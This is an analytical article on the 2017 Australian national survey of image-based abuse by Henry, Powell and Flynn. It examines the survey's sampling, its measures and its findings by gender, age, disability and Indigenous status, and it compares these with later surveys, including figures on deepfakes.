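# "Not Just 'Revenge Pornography'": the 2017 survey of image-based abuse in Australia

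## What was the survey, and what did it ask?

Image-based abuse means taking, distributing or threatening to distribute a nude or sexual image of someone without their consent. In May 2017, Henry, Powell and Flynn published *Not Just 'Revenge Pornography'*, a nine-page summary of the first national survey in Australia devoted to the subject. Of 4,274 respondents aged 16 to 49, 23% said they had experienced at least one of these three forms of abuse, which the researchers rounded to "1 in 5 Australians" in their headline.

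Nicola Henry and Anastasia Powell, of RMIT University in Melbourne, and Asher Flynn, of Monash University, wrote *Not Just 'Revenge Pornography'* together. They had already written to a New South Wales inquiry into privacy about the same problem (Henry, Powell and Flynn, 2015, *Submission to the NSW Standing Committee on Law and Justice Inquiry*). La Trobe University (Henry's employer in 2015), the Criminology Research Council and the Australian Research Council funded the survey. Flynn was primary chief investigator on the criminology grant, with Henry and Powell as chief investigators, but Monash University's launch press release, *Not just 'revenge porn'*, gives Henry the title of chief investigator.

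### Why the authors dropped "revenge pornography"

"Revenge pornography" is a media term that usually refers to an ex-partner sharing intimate images out of spite. Henry and colleagues had found in earlier research that friends, relatives, current partners, acquaintances and strangers also misuse such images. Some do it for control, money, sexual gratification or status among their peers rather than revenge. The word "pornography" is also misleading because it likens the images to a legal commercial product, regardless of what they show or how they were made. Many of them would not strike an ordinary person as pornography.

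Their example is a nurse in Sydney who photographed a patient's genitals while the woman was under anaesthetic. According to SBS's *Woman wants law changes after hospital pic*, colleagues reported the nurse, and the private hospital sacked her. The patient went to the police, but they could not lay a charge because the New South Wales offence applied only where the photographer sought sexual gratification. The patient's lawyer guessed that the nurse had meant to humiliate a large woman, but the patient said she did not know the motive. The case involved no ex-partner and nothing like commercial pornography. The wrong was taking the picture, and nobody in the story reports that the nurse passed it on.

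"Not Just 'Revenge Pornography'" criticised public discussion for focusing on the distribution of intimate images and neglecting the taking of images and threats to share them. Taking images includes secretly filming people in bedrooms and bathrooms, and photographing up a skirt ("upskirting") or down a top ("downblousing"). Threats include sextortion, where someone threatens to release an intimate image to force the victim to do something. A violent partner may use an image to stop a woman from leaving or seeking a court order, and a stranger from a dating site may demand money or more pictures.

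In *Responding to 'revenge pornography'*, the full report on the project, Henry, Flynn and Powell (2019) added a legal argument. In New Zealand, the United Kingdom and much of the United States, prosecutors had to prove that the perpetrator intended to cause distress, so a man who traded images to impress his friends could escape conviction. They called this "arguably" a result of framing the whole problem as revenge. They offer no evidence that legislators reasoned this way, but the gap in the law is real whatever its cause.

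A Senate committee of the Parliament of Australia had also looked for a better name, and in February 2016 it recommended that governments use "non-consensual sharing of intimate images". That phrase drops the words "revenge" and "pornography" but doesn't cover taking images or making threats. "Image-based abuse" covers taking, sharing and threats, as does "image-based sexual abuse", which the British law professors Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley had promoted and the Australian authors also use. In *Image-based sexual abuse*, a short paper for the Australian Institute of Criminology, Henry, Flynn and Powell (2019) acknowledged that the term "revenge pornography" had helped to draw attention to the issue, and they kept it, in quotation marks, in the titles of both their main reports.

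### The project around the survey

The survey was one part of a study of how Australian law dealt with this abuse. The researchers began with a roundtable in Melbourne in February 2016, where about 70 invited people from government, the police, the judiciary, legal services and sexual assault services heard law reform experts from England, Canada and the United States. From April 2016 they held 44 interviews with 52 stakeholders: 30 in Victoria, 12 in New South Wales and 10 in South Australia. Victoria and South Australia were then the only Australian jurisdictions with specific laws against distribution, and New South Wales was holding an inquiry. Nineteen of the interviewees worked in domestic violence and sexual assault services, 14 were legal or policy experts and 7 were police officers. The researchers also compared the three states' laws with those of Canada, New Zealand, the United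 Kingdom and the United States, and obtained figures on offences reported to police in Victoria.

The full report places the survey last, after the interviews and the legal review, but the work overlapped. Fieldwork for the survey took place in 2016 and the interviews continued until October 2017, so the recommendations of May 2017 could draw only on the interviews held by then. In a later stage of the research, Powell, Scott and colleagues surveyed 6,109 respondents in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand for *A multi-country study of image-based sexual abuse*.

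### Who answered

Powell and Henry had asked a few questions about intimate images in a 2014 survey of digital harassment. For the 2016 survey, the team recruited participants through Research Now, a company with an opt-in panel of people who volunteer to answer online surveys.

The operators of a probability panel instead select people at random, from sources such as addresses or telephone numbers, so that each person has a known chance of selection and a statistician can work out a margin of error. With volunteers, nobody knows that chance. Researchers can still make the sample resemble the population on traits they can measure, and here they set quotas for gender, age and sexuality, guided by official statistics. Quotas don't correct for differences in other traits. If people who join online panels spend more time online than other people and so experience more of this abuse, even a sample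 that met every quota would give too high a figure.

Henry and colleagues had practical reasons for accepting this. A growing share of people in the age group had no landline, which weakens telephone surveys. Panel members have agreed in advance to be contacted, so answers come in quickly, and the method is cheap. They openly described their respondents as a "non-generalisable community sample".

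The recruitment figures come from *Image-based sexual abuse*, a journal paper by Powell, Henry and colleagues on the same survey. Research Now invited 113,294 Australian residents, and 4,303 (3.8%) responded. The researchers attribute this low rate to the difficulty of recruiting men aged 16 to 24. They then excluded 29 transgender and non-binary respondents, who were too few for robust statistical analysis, leaving 2,406 women and 1,868 men.

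Despite the quotas, the sample did not match the Australian population. Only 249 respondents (6%) were aged 16 to 19, although those ages make up four of the 34 years the survey covered. Lesbian, gay and bisexual people made up 12% of the sample, compared with the figure of about 3% that Powell and colleagues took from the Census. The team chose ages 16 to 49 because that range includes the adults at highest risk of sexual and family violence, as well as most users of mobile phones and the internet. The 23% therefore applies to a more exposed group than Australian adults in general.

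Participants learned that the study would examine "attitudes and experiences of sex, technology and relationships". The description does not mention image-based abuse, which lowers the risk that victims took part because they had abuse to report. However, people comfortable with the subject of sex may have been more willing to continue after reading this.

Before the fieldwork, the researchers tested the questions in cognitive interviews, in which test readers typically explain how they understand each item, and then on a pilot sample. At least one poor question remained in the survey. Respondents who had seen or received a sexual image of another person were asked whether they thought that person had agreed to it, and about 70% of the sample gave no answer. Henry and colleagues left those results out of their detailed findings.

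### How the 23% came about

The questionnaire opened with general matters such as internet use, online dating and sending sexual pictures of oneself. The questions on abuse asked about anything since the age of 16. For taking, for distribution and for threats in turn, respondents answered yes or no to a list of images of themselves, which Powell and colleagues print in an appendix:

- partly clothed
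- with breasts, including nipples, visible (women only)
- completely nude
- with genitals visible
- engaged in a sex act
- showering, bathing or toileting
- in a sex act to which they had not agreed
- up their skirt (women only)
- of their cleavage (women only)

Women thus answered 27 questions and men 18, which matters for any comparison between them.

The survey's headline figure of 23% counts everyone who answered yes to at least one of 18 questions about image-based abuse. A woman whose boyfriend once photographed her in the shower without asking counts the same as a man who answered yes to all 18. In the full report, 864 respondents said that someone had photographed or filmed them without consent, 454 reported that images had been distributed, and 368 reported threats. Many reported more than one of these behaviours, so the total is 969 people, or 22.7% of the sample. Monash University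 announced the research as being about "revenge porn", but most of the people counted, 864 of the 969, had reported being photographed or filmed without consent. The other 105 reported only distribution, threats or both.

How much an image had to show is less certain. In the summary, Henry and colleagues list nudity, visible breasts or genitals, sex acts, showering or bathing, upskirting and downblousing, but not partial clothing. In the journal paper, the list includes partial clothing, and a yes to any item counts. If the 23% was calculated the same way, some of those respondents may have reported only a picture in which they were partly dressed.

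The survey asked about altered images, which someone has drawn, edited or generated to show a real person in a sexual way. But it did so among the questions on dating and sexual pictures, and the researchers did not count anyone as a victim in the published total for answering yes. This fits poorly with the definition Henry and colleagues gave in the Institute of Criminology paper, where creating an image includes adding a person's face to an existing nude or sexual one.

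The survey then asked anyone who reported abuse about their most recent experience: who did it, whether it was part of a pattern of harassment, where the image was shared, whether identifying details went with it, how they felt and what they did next. The later percentages on perpetrators and fear therefore cover only each victim's most recent incident. If an ex-partner threatened a woman when she was 20 and a colleague did so when she was 35, only the colleague is counted. The survey also asked respondents whether they had taken, distributed or threatened to distribute images of other people.

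One of the background questions asked about disability, which the survey defined as needing help, sometimes or always, with daily living, body movement or communication. By this definition, 561 respondents had a disability.

### Measuring distress and attitudes

The researchers measured distress with the K10, or Kessler scale, a standard set of ten questions about the past 30 days, such as how often the person felt depressed or felt tired for no good reason. Each answer scores from 1 (none of the time) to 5 (all of the time), so totals run from 10 to 50. Henry and colleagues treated 22 or more as high distress, following earlier Australian work that had checked the scale against clinical diagnoses. The K10 is a screening tool, so a high score is a reason to look for depression or anxiety but does not diagnose either. It also covers only the past month, while the abuse may have happened at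 any point since the respondent was 16.

The team developed its own attitude scale, modelled on scales that measure belief in myths about rape. Some of its 18 statements play down the harm or excuse the perpetrator, such as one suggesting that women exaggerate how much a leaked image affects them. Others blame the victim, such as one saying that people should know better than to take nude selfies. Respondents rated each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), with no labels on the points between. Totals could range from 18 to 126, and the researchers classed those up to 54 as low endorsement, 55 to 90 as moderate and 91 or more as high.

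That lower boundary is low enough to make such attitudes look more widespread. A total of 54 across the 18 statements means an average answer of 3. Henry and colleagues describe this as neutral, but the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, which would give a total of 72. Someone who totals 60 has on balance disagreed with the statements but still counts as a moderate endorser. The finding that about half of the men and a third of the women held these attitudes combines the moderate and high bands, so it includes such people. Henry and colleagues report one other statement separately, that sharing a nude or sexual image without permission should be a crime, because it did not correlate well enough with the other items.

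## Who reported abuse, by whom, and with what effects?

One in five respondents (20.2%) said someone had taken a nude or sexual image of them without consent, about twice the share who reported distribution (10.6%). Threats were reported by 8.6%. The group figures below come from the full report by Henry and colleagues.

| Group | Respondents | Taking | Distribution | Threats | Any of the three |
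|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,274 | 20.2% (864) | 10.6% (454) | 8.6% (368) | 22.7% (969) |
| Women | 2,406 | 19.2% | 9.2% | 7.1% | 21.8% |
| Men | 1,868 | 21.5% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 23.8% |
| Aged 16 to 19 | 249 | 26.5% | 13.3% | 11.2% | 30.9% |
| Aged 20 to 29 | 1,135 | 23.3% | 14.0% | 12.6% | 27.0% |
| Aged 30 to 39 | 1,451 | 20.4% | 12.7% | 10.5% | 22.4% |
| Aged 40 to 49 | 1,439 | 16.5% | 5.4% | 3.1% | 18.1% |
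| Heterosexual | 3,764 | 18.5% | 9.3% | 7.4% | 20.8% |
| Lesbian, gay or bisexual | 510 | 32.9% | 20.6% | 17.5% | 36.3% |
| Indigenous | 133 | 46.6% | 36.8% | 36.1% | 50.4% |
| Not Indigenous | 4,134 | 19.3% | 9.8% | 7.7% | 21.7% |
| With a disability | 561 | 53.1% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 56.1% |
| No disability | 3,679 | 15.2% | 5.8% | 3.7% | 17.6% |

Rates of reported abuse were highest among respondents with a disability and among Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander respondents, though both figures should be treated with more caution than the rest. Rates did not differ significantly by language spoken at home, country of birth, education or income.

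Older respondents reported less abuse than younger ones, even though the questions covered everything since the age of 16. A 45-year-old was reporting on nearly thirty years and an 18-year-old on two, so older respondents would have reported more if the risk had stayed constant over time. The most likely explanation is that camera phones arrived later in the older group's lives, although forgetting would produce the same pattern.

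Of the respondents who reported that someone had taken an image of them without consent, 45% also reported distribution. That is about 390 people, or roughly six in seven of the 454 who reported distribution. This doesn't fit the usual picture of revenge pornography, in which a woman gives her boyfriend a photo and he passes it on after they separate. However, Henry and colleagues do not report whether the images taken were the same ones that were distributed.

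### Abuse that victims never discover

All these rates leave out abuse that the victim doesn't know about, such as when an ex-partner posts a woman's picture on a closed forum and nobody tells her. Respondents who knew their images had been distributed mostly named text messages, email, Snapchat, Facebook and sites such as Reddit and Tumblr, and 40% said the images had appeared in more than one place. Very few named a "revenge pornography" website. Henry and colleagues point out that people are most likely to find out about an image when it circulates among those they know. The answers therefore show where victims discover images, which may not be where most images are shared.

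The survey should undercount threats less, since a threat usually has to reach the victim to work. For distribution, the undercount may differ by gender. Powell and colleagues cite a study of 134 non-consensual photographs on seven websites in which 92% of the victims were women. If most people pictured on such sites never learn of it, the survey undercounts women more than men.

### Women and men

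In 2017 Henry and colleagues said that women and men were equally likely to report abuse. The overall rates, 21.8% and 23.8%, are close, and the difference is not statistically significant. Women were asked nine extra questions, and one in ten women reported a picture of their cleavage. Counting only the questions that both sexes answered would probably have lowered the women's rate and could not have raised it.

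Based on the published figures, about 21% of heterosexual men and 20% of heterosexual women reported abuse. The rate was higher among gay and bisexual men (39%), who made up 14% of the men in the sample, but this does not explain the high rate among men overall.

Men reported more distribution and threats than women, though only by about three percentage points, so "equally likely" is not quite right for either. Henry and colleagues mark neither difference as significant, but a standard chi-square test on their own counts finds that both are (p below 0.001). Powell and colleagues' 2019 survey of the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand also found that men reported more distribution (24% of men against 18% of women) and more threats (21% against 17%), although eSafety's 2017 survey found the reverse for distribution.

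Men were the main perpetrators against both sexes. Overall, 54% of victims said the perpetrator was a man and 33% said it was a woman, while the other 13% did not know or named a mixed group. Women named a man more often than men did (57% compared with 50%). The gap was widest for the taking of images, where 65% of women and 51% of men named a man. Among victims of taking, 80% of gay and bisexual men named a male perpetrator, while heterosexual men named men and women equally often (43% each).

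Few people who reported that images of them had been taken without consent said the perpetrator was a stranger, but the share was higher among women (12%) than men (5%). Henry and colleagues attribute this difference to upskirting, downblousing and other covert photography.

### Partners, fear and domestic violence

Most victims knew the perpetrator. A partner or ex-partner was responsible in 39% of women's cases and 30% of men's, and most of the rest involved friends, relatives or acquaintances. The difference between women and men was largest for threats, where 38% of women and 23% of men named a partner or ex-partner. For the taking of images, the figures were 45% and 39%.

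Henry and colleagues do not give the counts behind the overall figures of 39% and 30%. They probably averaged the percentages for taking, distribution and threats, since the simple average is 38.9% for women and 29.2% for men. If so, a person who reported all three behaviours is counted three times, and threats, which were less common, have the same weight as taking.

These percentages are also easy to misread because they are shares of victims. Among all respondents, 2.7% of women and 2.4% of men reported threats from a partner or ex-partner, and 8.6% of women and 8.5% of men reported that a partner or ex-partner had taken images of them without consent. Women and men were therefore about equally likely to report abuse by a partner. Partners make up a smaller share of the men's cases because men reported more abuse by other people they knew. For example, 7.3% of all men and 3.9% of all women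 reported threats from someone they knew who was not a partner or ex-partner.

Women's experiences look worse than men's when it comes to fear. The table shows the share of victims who said the abuse had made them "very" or "extremely" fearful for their safety.

| Behaviour | All victims | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking | 28% | 32% | 23% |
| Distribution | 39% | 40% | 36% |
| Threats | 46% | 50% | 42% |

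Many legal definitions of stalking and domestic abuse require the victim to fear for her safety. Henry and colleagues drew on this and the figures on partners to suggest that some image-based abuse "may be associated with stalking and/or domestic violence", particularly for women. The interviews with domestic violence services support this inference, which is reasonable. But the published results don't show how many victims suffered other violence from a partner. They also report relationship and fear separately, so we cannot tell whether the women who feared for their safety were the ones whose partners had threatened them. The survey included a question about whether the incident was a one-off or part of a pattern of abuse by the same person, but the full report gives no result for it.

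The 2019 survey by Powell and colleagues asked victims about their most significant experience and whether the same perpetrator had abused them in other ways. Women and men were about equally likely to say yes (59% and 60%). Women more often said the perpetrator had tried to limit or control them (22% against 15%) or had physically harmed them (10% against 6%), while men more often reported further image-based abuse (25% against 18%). These figures cover all perpetrators, including friends and strangers, so they don't give a rate of partner violence among victims.

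### Respondents who admitted abuse

The 2016 survey also asked people what they had done to others, and 13.7% of men and 7.4% of women admitted taking, distributing or threatening to distribute an image of someone without consent. These percentages exclude 221 people who left some of the questions unanswered. Powell and colleagues give an overall rate of 11.1% in the abstract of their journal paper, but 411 out of 4,053 people is 10.1%. The lower figure agrees with the "one in 10" in RMIT's *Australian-first research investigates perpetration of image-based sexual abuse*.

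People have reason to hide that they have committed image-based abuse, even in an anonymous survey, so the true rates are probably higher. The split between the sexes is consistent with what victims said. With equal numbers of men and women in the sample, about 35% of the self-declared perpetrators would be women, and victims identified 33% of perpetrators as female.

Perpetrators mostly targeted people close to them. Of those who had taken an image, 40% named a partner or ex-partner as the most recent victim. Family members were the victims in 20% of cases of taking an image and 25% of threats. As in the victims' accounts, the targets were not overwhelmingly female. Of those who took images, 44% had targeted women and 37% men, and the rest named both or did not know.

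Of the 411 respondents who admitted abuse, 292 (71%) also reported being victims, compared with 16% of those who admitted none. Powell and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic related to the odds of admitting abuse, holding the others constant. Men had 1.78 times the odds of women. Receiving threats was the strongest predictor, with 4.67 times the odds of people who had not received them. Some victims may have retaliated, or people who exchange a lot of sexual images may be more likely both to commit abuse and to experience it. The survey did not establish which came first, and Powell and colleagues warn against reading the link as cause and effect.

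### Did the abuse cause the distress?

On the K10, a measure of psychological distress, 67% of respondents who reported that someone had taken images of them without consent scored in the high-distress range. So did 75% of those who reported distribution and 80% of those who reported threats. Victims were almost twice as likely as non-victims to score this high, which implies that roughly a third of non-victims did too.

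In 2017, Henry and colleagues wrote that threats "cause greater psychological distress" than taking or distributing images. In the full report, they wrote that moderate to severe depression or anxiety "affected" 75% of victims of distribution. The K10 can't support either statement, because it is only a screening tool and covers just the past month. For example, a 49-year-old may have reported distress from a month in 2016 and abuse involving a photograph from the 1980s.

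The researchers also measured abuse and distress in a single survey, so they can't tell which came first. Abuse may lead to distress, but a person who is already depressed or isolated may be an easier target. Something else, such as a violent relationship, may cause both. Many of the same people reported taking, distribution and threats, so the rise from 67% to 80% does not isolate the effect of a threat.

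Disability is one reason to doubt that the abuse itself explains the differences in distress. Respondents with a disability made up 35% of victims who reported the taking of images, 53% of those who reported distribution and 63% of those who reported threats, but under 8% of non-victims. Distress rises in the same order. People who need help with movement or communication may have high distress for reasons unrelated to images, and Henry and colleagues published no comparison that takes disability into account.

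The fear question is better evidence of harm than the K10, because it measured how victims felt as a result of the incident. In the 2019 survey, 90% of women and 78% of men reported emotional concerns from their most significant experience. *Nonconsensual Dissemination of Sexual Images Among Adolescents* also found more depression among young people whose images others had shared, but no difference in self-esteem. I expect a study that followed people over time would find some effect on distress, but we can't tell from this survey how large it would be.

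### Sexual selfies

Among respondents who had voluntarily shared or made a sexual image of themselves, 37% reported abuse, compared with 10% of those who had not. The rate was about 46% among people who had felt pressured to send an image or had sent one unwillingly.

Part of this difference is probably direct, because once an image exists, somebody can misuse it. Part may come from age, since respondents in their twenties shared the most images and reported more abuse than older respondents. The person who pressures someone to send an image may also be the one who later misuses it. Avoiding selfies does not remove the risk, since 238 of the 969 victims had never voluntarily shared or made such an image. Most people who had shared or made one reported no abuse.

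Henry and colleagues changed several of these figures between 2017 and 2019 without explaining why. The 2017 summary put voluntary sending at 54% of men, 47% of women and 47% overall. These cannot all be right, because the overall figure has to fall between those for men and women. The full report and the Institute of Criminology paper both give 50%, 42% and 46%. The figure for respondents in their twenties fell from 61% to 57%, and the figure for those aged 16 to 19 from 52% to 43%. The revised figures still show men sending more than women. The main rates of abuse did not change, except that the overall rate for men was 23% in the summary and rounds to 24% on the later counts.

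### Attitudes to victims and to the law

About 80% of respondents agreed that sharing a nude or sexual image without permission should be a crime (81% in the 2019 reports). Women agreed more often than men (84% against 77%), but victims and non-victims agreed equally often. Among people who admitted committing abuse, 77% agreed.

70% of respondents agreed that people "should know better" than to take nude selfies at all, even if they keep them to themselves, and 62% agreed that a person who sends an image is at least partly responsible if it ends up online. People can hold these views and still support a criminal law, but victims who expect to be blamed may not ask for help.

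The 62% may overstate how many people agreed. The average answer to that statement was 3.99, almost exactly the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. Henry and colleagues do not say which answers they counted as agreement. If they treated 3 as neutral, as they did for the scale as a whole, both the 62% and the 70% include people who chose the midpoint, 4. Women were no more lenient than men on the selfie statement, averaging 4.57 to men's 4.52.

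Among victims, 53% had moderate or high scores for attitudes that played down the abuse, excused it or blamed victims, compared with 35% of non-victims and 66% of respondents who admitted abuse. The difference between victims and non-victims came from playing down the harm and excusing perpetrators, as victims did not score significantly higher on blame. Powell and colleagues found something similar in 2019 and suggested that victims may minimise the harm to protect themselves.

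The overall figures for these attitudes also changed slightly, from 50% of men and 30% of women in 2017 to 49% and 32% in the results chapter of the full report. The report's executive summary still gives the 2017 figures.

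## How well do the numbers hold up?

In 2019, Henry and colleagues wrote that researchers should check their results against a more representative sample, though they believed a second survey had already done part of this. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, had commissioned them to adapt the questionnaire for a new national survey, which they ran with Melbourne's Social Research Centre in May 2017. In the Commissioner's *Image-Based Abuse National Survey* (2017), 11% of adults said that someone had posted or sent on a nude or sexual image of them without consent. The 2016 figure for distribution was 10.6%, and Henry and colleagues took the agreement as "further validation" of their findings.

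The totals agree only because the two samples differed in age, so the eSafety survey did not repeat the first result. eSafety included people in their seventies, and just 4% of those aged 46 or over reported distribution. Among 18- to 45-year-olds, 20% of women and 16% of men reported it. The first survey's 10.6% comes from people aged 16 to 49, so at comparable ages eSafety's respondents reported about one and a half times as much distribution.

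eSafety recruited its sample from both Life in Australia, the Social Research Centre's probability panel, and an opt-in panel, but didn't report how many people came from each. Henry and colleagues' description of the sample as "representative (probability-based)" is therefore only partly accurate. The opt-in respondents raise the same doubts as the 2016 respondents.

Many of the pictures were also less explicit than "nude or sexual" suggests. When eSafety asked victims what the most recent one showed, 21% said they were partly clothed and 14% said it showed their cleavage. Only 16% chose an answer involving nudity, bathing or a sex act, and 35% did not know. A survey that counted only nude images would probably have found a much lower rate.

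### Women, men and distribution

eSafety reported that 15% of women and 7% of men had experienced distribution. In 2016 the difference ran the other way, and it was statistically significant (9.2% of women against 12.5% of men). In 2019 Henry and colleagues acknowledged the conflict with eSafety and took it as a reason to fund population surveys.

eSafety's totals for women and men are hard to reconcile with its figures by age group. If half of Australian adults are aged 18 to 45, and 20% of younger women and 4% of older women reported distribution, the total for women should be about 12%. For men, 16% and 4% give about 10%. eSafety published 15% for women and 7% for men. Those totals would require more than two thirds of the women, but only a quarter of the men, to be under 46. Rounding can't explain this. The calculation is not eSafety's, and it doesn't cast doubt on the overall figure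 of 11%, which is the average of both the published and the calculated totals.

The make-up of the sample may be responsible. eSafety first planned to survey women aged 15 to 45 and added other adults later. eSafety's *Prevalence and pathways* lists 3,216 women and only 903 men, and at least three quarters of the women were 45 or younger. If the analysts did not fully correct for age, the women's total would be too high.

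The sample also included a "boost" of 200 women aged 15 to 45, recruited because they had experienced image-based abuse. Analysts normally leave such women out of prevalence figures or give them less weight. Nothing shows that eSafety's analysts didn't do this, but the published summary has no weighting notes. At full weight, adding 200 victims to 2,417 women with a true rate of 13% would raise the rate to 20%, and 13% is lower than the 16% for younger men. Until eSafety publishes the weights, the "twice as likely" claim is unreliable. The age groups support a smaller gap, with rates of 20% for younger women and 16% for younger men, and no gap among older adults.

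Other surveys with representative samples also tend to find higher rates among women and girls. *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026) cites the Australian Child Maltreatment Study, which collected its data in 2021 and found that 10.9% of girls and 3.8% of boys had a sexual image shared without their consent before they turned 18. Henry and colleagues cite an American survey of 3,002 people by Lenhart, Ybarra and Price-Feeney, in which 3% of women and 2% of men said that someone had posted a sexual photo of them without consent, and 4% of women and 2% of men reported threats.

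Surveys of commercial online panels tend to find equal rates for men and women, or more male victims. In the 2014 survey by Powell and Henry, 11% of men and 7% of women reported distribution. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, surveyed YouGov's panels in ten countries and found a rate of 12% for both sexes. They suggest that their results may differ from eSafety's because men have recently been targeted for sextortion and because women never discover some of the abuse. The type of panel may matter too, because some people on opt-in panels do not answer honestly.

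### Careless answers and the disability figures

People who take online surveys for rewards sometimes click through without reading. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested 11,114 respondents from American opt-in sources for Pew Research Center. Of these, 18% said yes to at least one of four claims that were almost certainly false for everyone, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, which was one of the four. The share who said yes to at least one was nine percentage points higher among men than women. Seven percent of respondents said yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon things. In a similar test in 2023, the figure was 8% on opt-in panels and between 1% and 2% on probability panels.

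Respondents who say yes to everything do the most damage to estimates of rare experiences. If 3% of a population has received a threat and another 5% of the sample says yes to everything, the survey will report about 8%. False answers are especially common among opt-in respondents who say they are young. In a 2022 experiment by Pew Research Center, 12% of those who said they were under 30 claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Mercer argues that insincere respondents often pretend to belong to groups where such answers are common, so the result is no reason to think that young people themselves are careless.

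The 2016 survey also used a volunteer panel and long lists of yes/no questions about uncommon events. Henry and colleagues describe no trap questions. The problem would show most clearly in the disability results. Respondents with a disability were 13% of the sample but made 230 of the 366 reports of threats from people who answered the disability question. Without these respondents, the rate of threats falls from 8.6% to 3.7%, distribution from 10.6% to 5.8%, and the headline figure from 23% to 18%.

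This could reflect real vulnerability. Someone who needs help to wash or dress has to let other people into the room, and a carer can take a picture. Someone who depends on the perpetrator for daily care is also less able to stop the abuse or leave.

On the other hand, a person who clicks yes throughout will report both a disability and every form of abuse. The share of respondents who reported a disability, 13%, is suspiciously high. In the 2016 Census, about 5% of Australians of all ages needed help with everyday activities, and that need is much less common before the age of 50. Online panels may attract people who spend more time at home, and some respondents may have read the question loosely, but the figure is still high.

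The published counts allow a further check that Henry and colleagues did not make. Of the 315 victims with a disability, 298 reported that images were taken, 237 that images were distributed and 230 that someone threatened to distribute them, so at least 135 (43%) must have reported all three. At most 136 (21%) of the 646 other victims can have done so. Repeated abuse by the same carer would create this overlap, and so would respondents answering yes automatically.

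The attitude scale gives some reason to suspect that some respondents answered carelessly. In the full report, 71% of respondents with a disability had moderate or high scores for playing down abuse, excusing it or blaming victims, compared with 35% of other respondents. Needing help with movement or communication is no obvious reason to excuse perpetrators, but anyone who agreed with every statement would get a high score, because all 18 count agreement as endorsement. Victims who answered honestly may also play down what happened to them, which could explain part of the difference.

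If 5% of the sample, or 214 people, had carelessly answered yes to every question, removing them would cut threats from 8.6% to 3.8% and distribution from 10.6% to 5.9%, but the overall figure would fall only from 22.7% to 18.6%. The headline of "1 in 5" could therefore still be roughly right despite a good deal of careless answering, while the true rate of threats could be less than half the reported one. The 5% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the share for this panel, and American panels in 2024 may well have been worse than an Australian one in 2016. Anyone with the raw data could test this by removing the people who said yes throughout.

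### Small groups

Some of the most quoted findings are based on few respondents. Henry and colleagues did not report margins of error, so the table gives 95% margins for the share reporting any image-based abuse, calculated from the published counts.

| Group | Respondents | Any abuse | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,274 | 22.7% | ±1.3 points | 21% to 24% |
| Indigenous | 133 | 50.4% | ±8.5 points | 42% to 59% |
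| With a disability | 561 | 56.1% | ±4.1 points | 52% to 60% |
| Aged 16 to 19 | 249 | 30.9% | ±5.7 points | 25% to 37% |
| Aged 20 to 29 | 1,135 | 27.0% | ±2.6 points | 24% to 30% |

These margins assume a random sample and honest answers, so the true uncertainty is larger. Even these margins are too wide to tell whether teenagers were at higher risk than people in their twenties.

The figure behind "1 in 2 Indigenous Australians" is so far above the 21.7% for other respondents that sampling error can't explain the difference, but false answers could. If 43 people, 1% of the whole sample, had wrongly described themselves as Indigenous and said yes to everything, the rate among the remaining 90 Indigenous respondents would be 27%. eSafety's survey suggests that the difference is real but smaller. In that survey, 25% of Indigenous respondents and 11% of others reported distribution, a ratio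 of a little over two. In 2016 the ratio was nearly four (36.8% against 9.8%).

### Altered images and deepfakes

The researchers left the question on altered images out of the 23%, but 793 respondents (18.6%) said they had discovered an altered image of themselves. Men said so more often than women (24.7% against 13.8%). Counting these respondents as victims would have put the headline figure somewhere between 23% and 41%, depending on how many had also reported other abuse.

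This rate is surprisingly high for 2016, before deepfakes appeared. The question required neither nudity nor a lack of consent, so a rude cartoon or a friend's joke with Photoshop would count. Careless answers may also have raised the rate.

Flynn and colleagues examined altered images more closely in the later survey of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a British paper on public exposure to deepfakes, reports that they found 14.1% of respondents had experienced some abuse involving deepfakes or other altered images. The rates were 11.3% for creation, 10.4% for distribution and 10.1% for threats. In 2023, Umbach and colleagues found that 8.0% of respondents across ten countries said someone had digitally altered images of their face or body to look nude or sexual. They also cite an earlier paper in which only 1.2% said someone had made a deepfake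 of them.

The fall from 18.6% to 1.2% can't be a real decline, because AI tools became far easier to use over these years. The rate dropped as the questions became narrower. Quoting the 2016 figure as an early measure of deepfake abuse would be a mistake.

Newer studies separate AI from other methods. Cubitt and colleagues surveyed Australian adolescents in March and April 2026 to produce the first national estimates of AI's part in online child sexual victimisation. EducationHQ, an education news site, reported that the sample included 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 and that AI featured in more than a quarter of cases of image-based child sexual abuse. At least one in 25 had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18, or had a close friend who had. Because that figure includes friends, the share of adolescents who were victims themselves is lower.

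*Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 3.5% of the Australian adults in a recent survey admitted creating, sharing or threatening to share AI-made sexual images of someone without consent. The full sample of 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States came from a market research company's online panels, so the doubts about yes-saying apply here too. The figure also doesn't measure the rate of victimisation, since one perpetrator can have many victims.

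### Is the abuse increasing?

The 23% figure from 2016 includes anyone who reported at least one of three behaviours, while in the 2014 survey about one in ten people reported each behaviour. Some 2017 coverage of *Not Just 'Revenge Pornography'* compared these figures and claimed that image-based abuse had more than doubled in two years. Henry and colleagues give the earlier figures for each behaviour, which allow a fairer comparison.

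| Behaviour | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking | 10.7% | 20.2% |
| Distribution | 10% | 10.6% |
| Threats | 9.6% | 8.6% |

Between the 2014 and 2016 surveys, reports of images being distributed barely changed, reports of threats fell slightly, and only reports of images being taken rose. Taking images may have become more common, but the two surveys can't show this because their questions and samples differed. In 2014 Powell and Henry asked only about "nude or semi-nude" images, while the detailed list used in 2016 may have prompted people to remember incidents they would otherwise have overlooked. The 2014 sample was also older, at 18 to 54.

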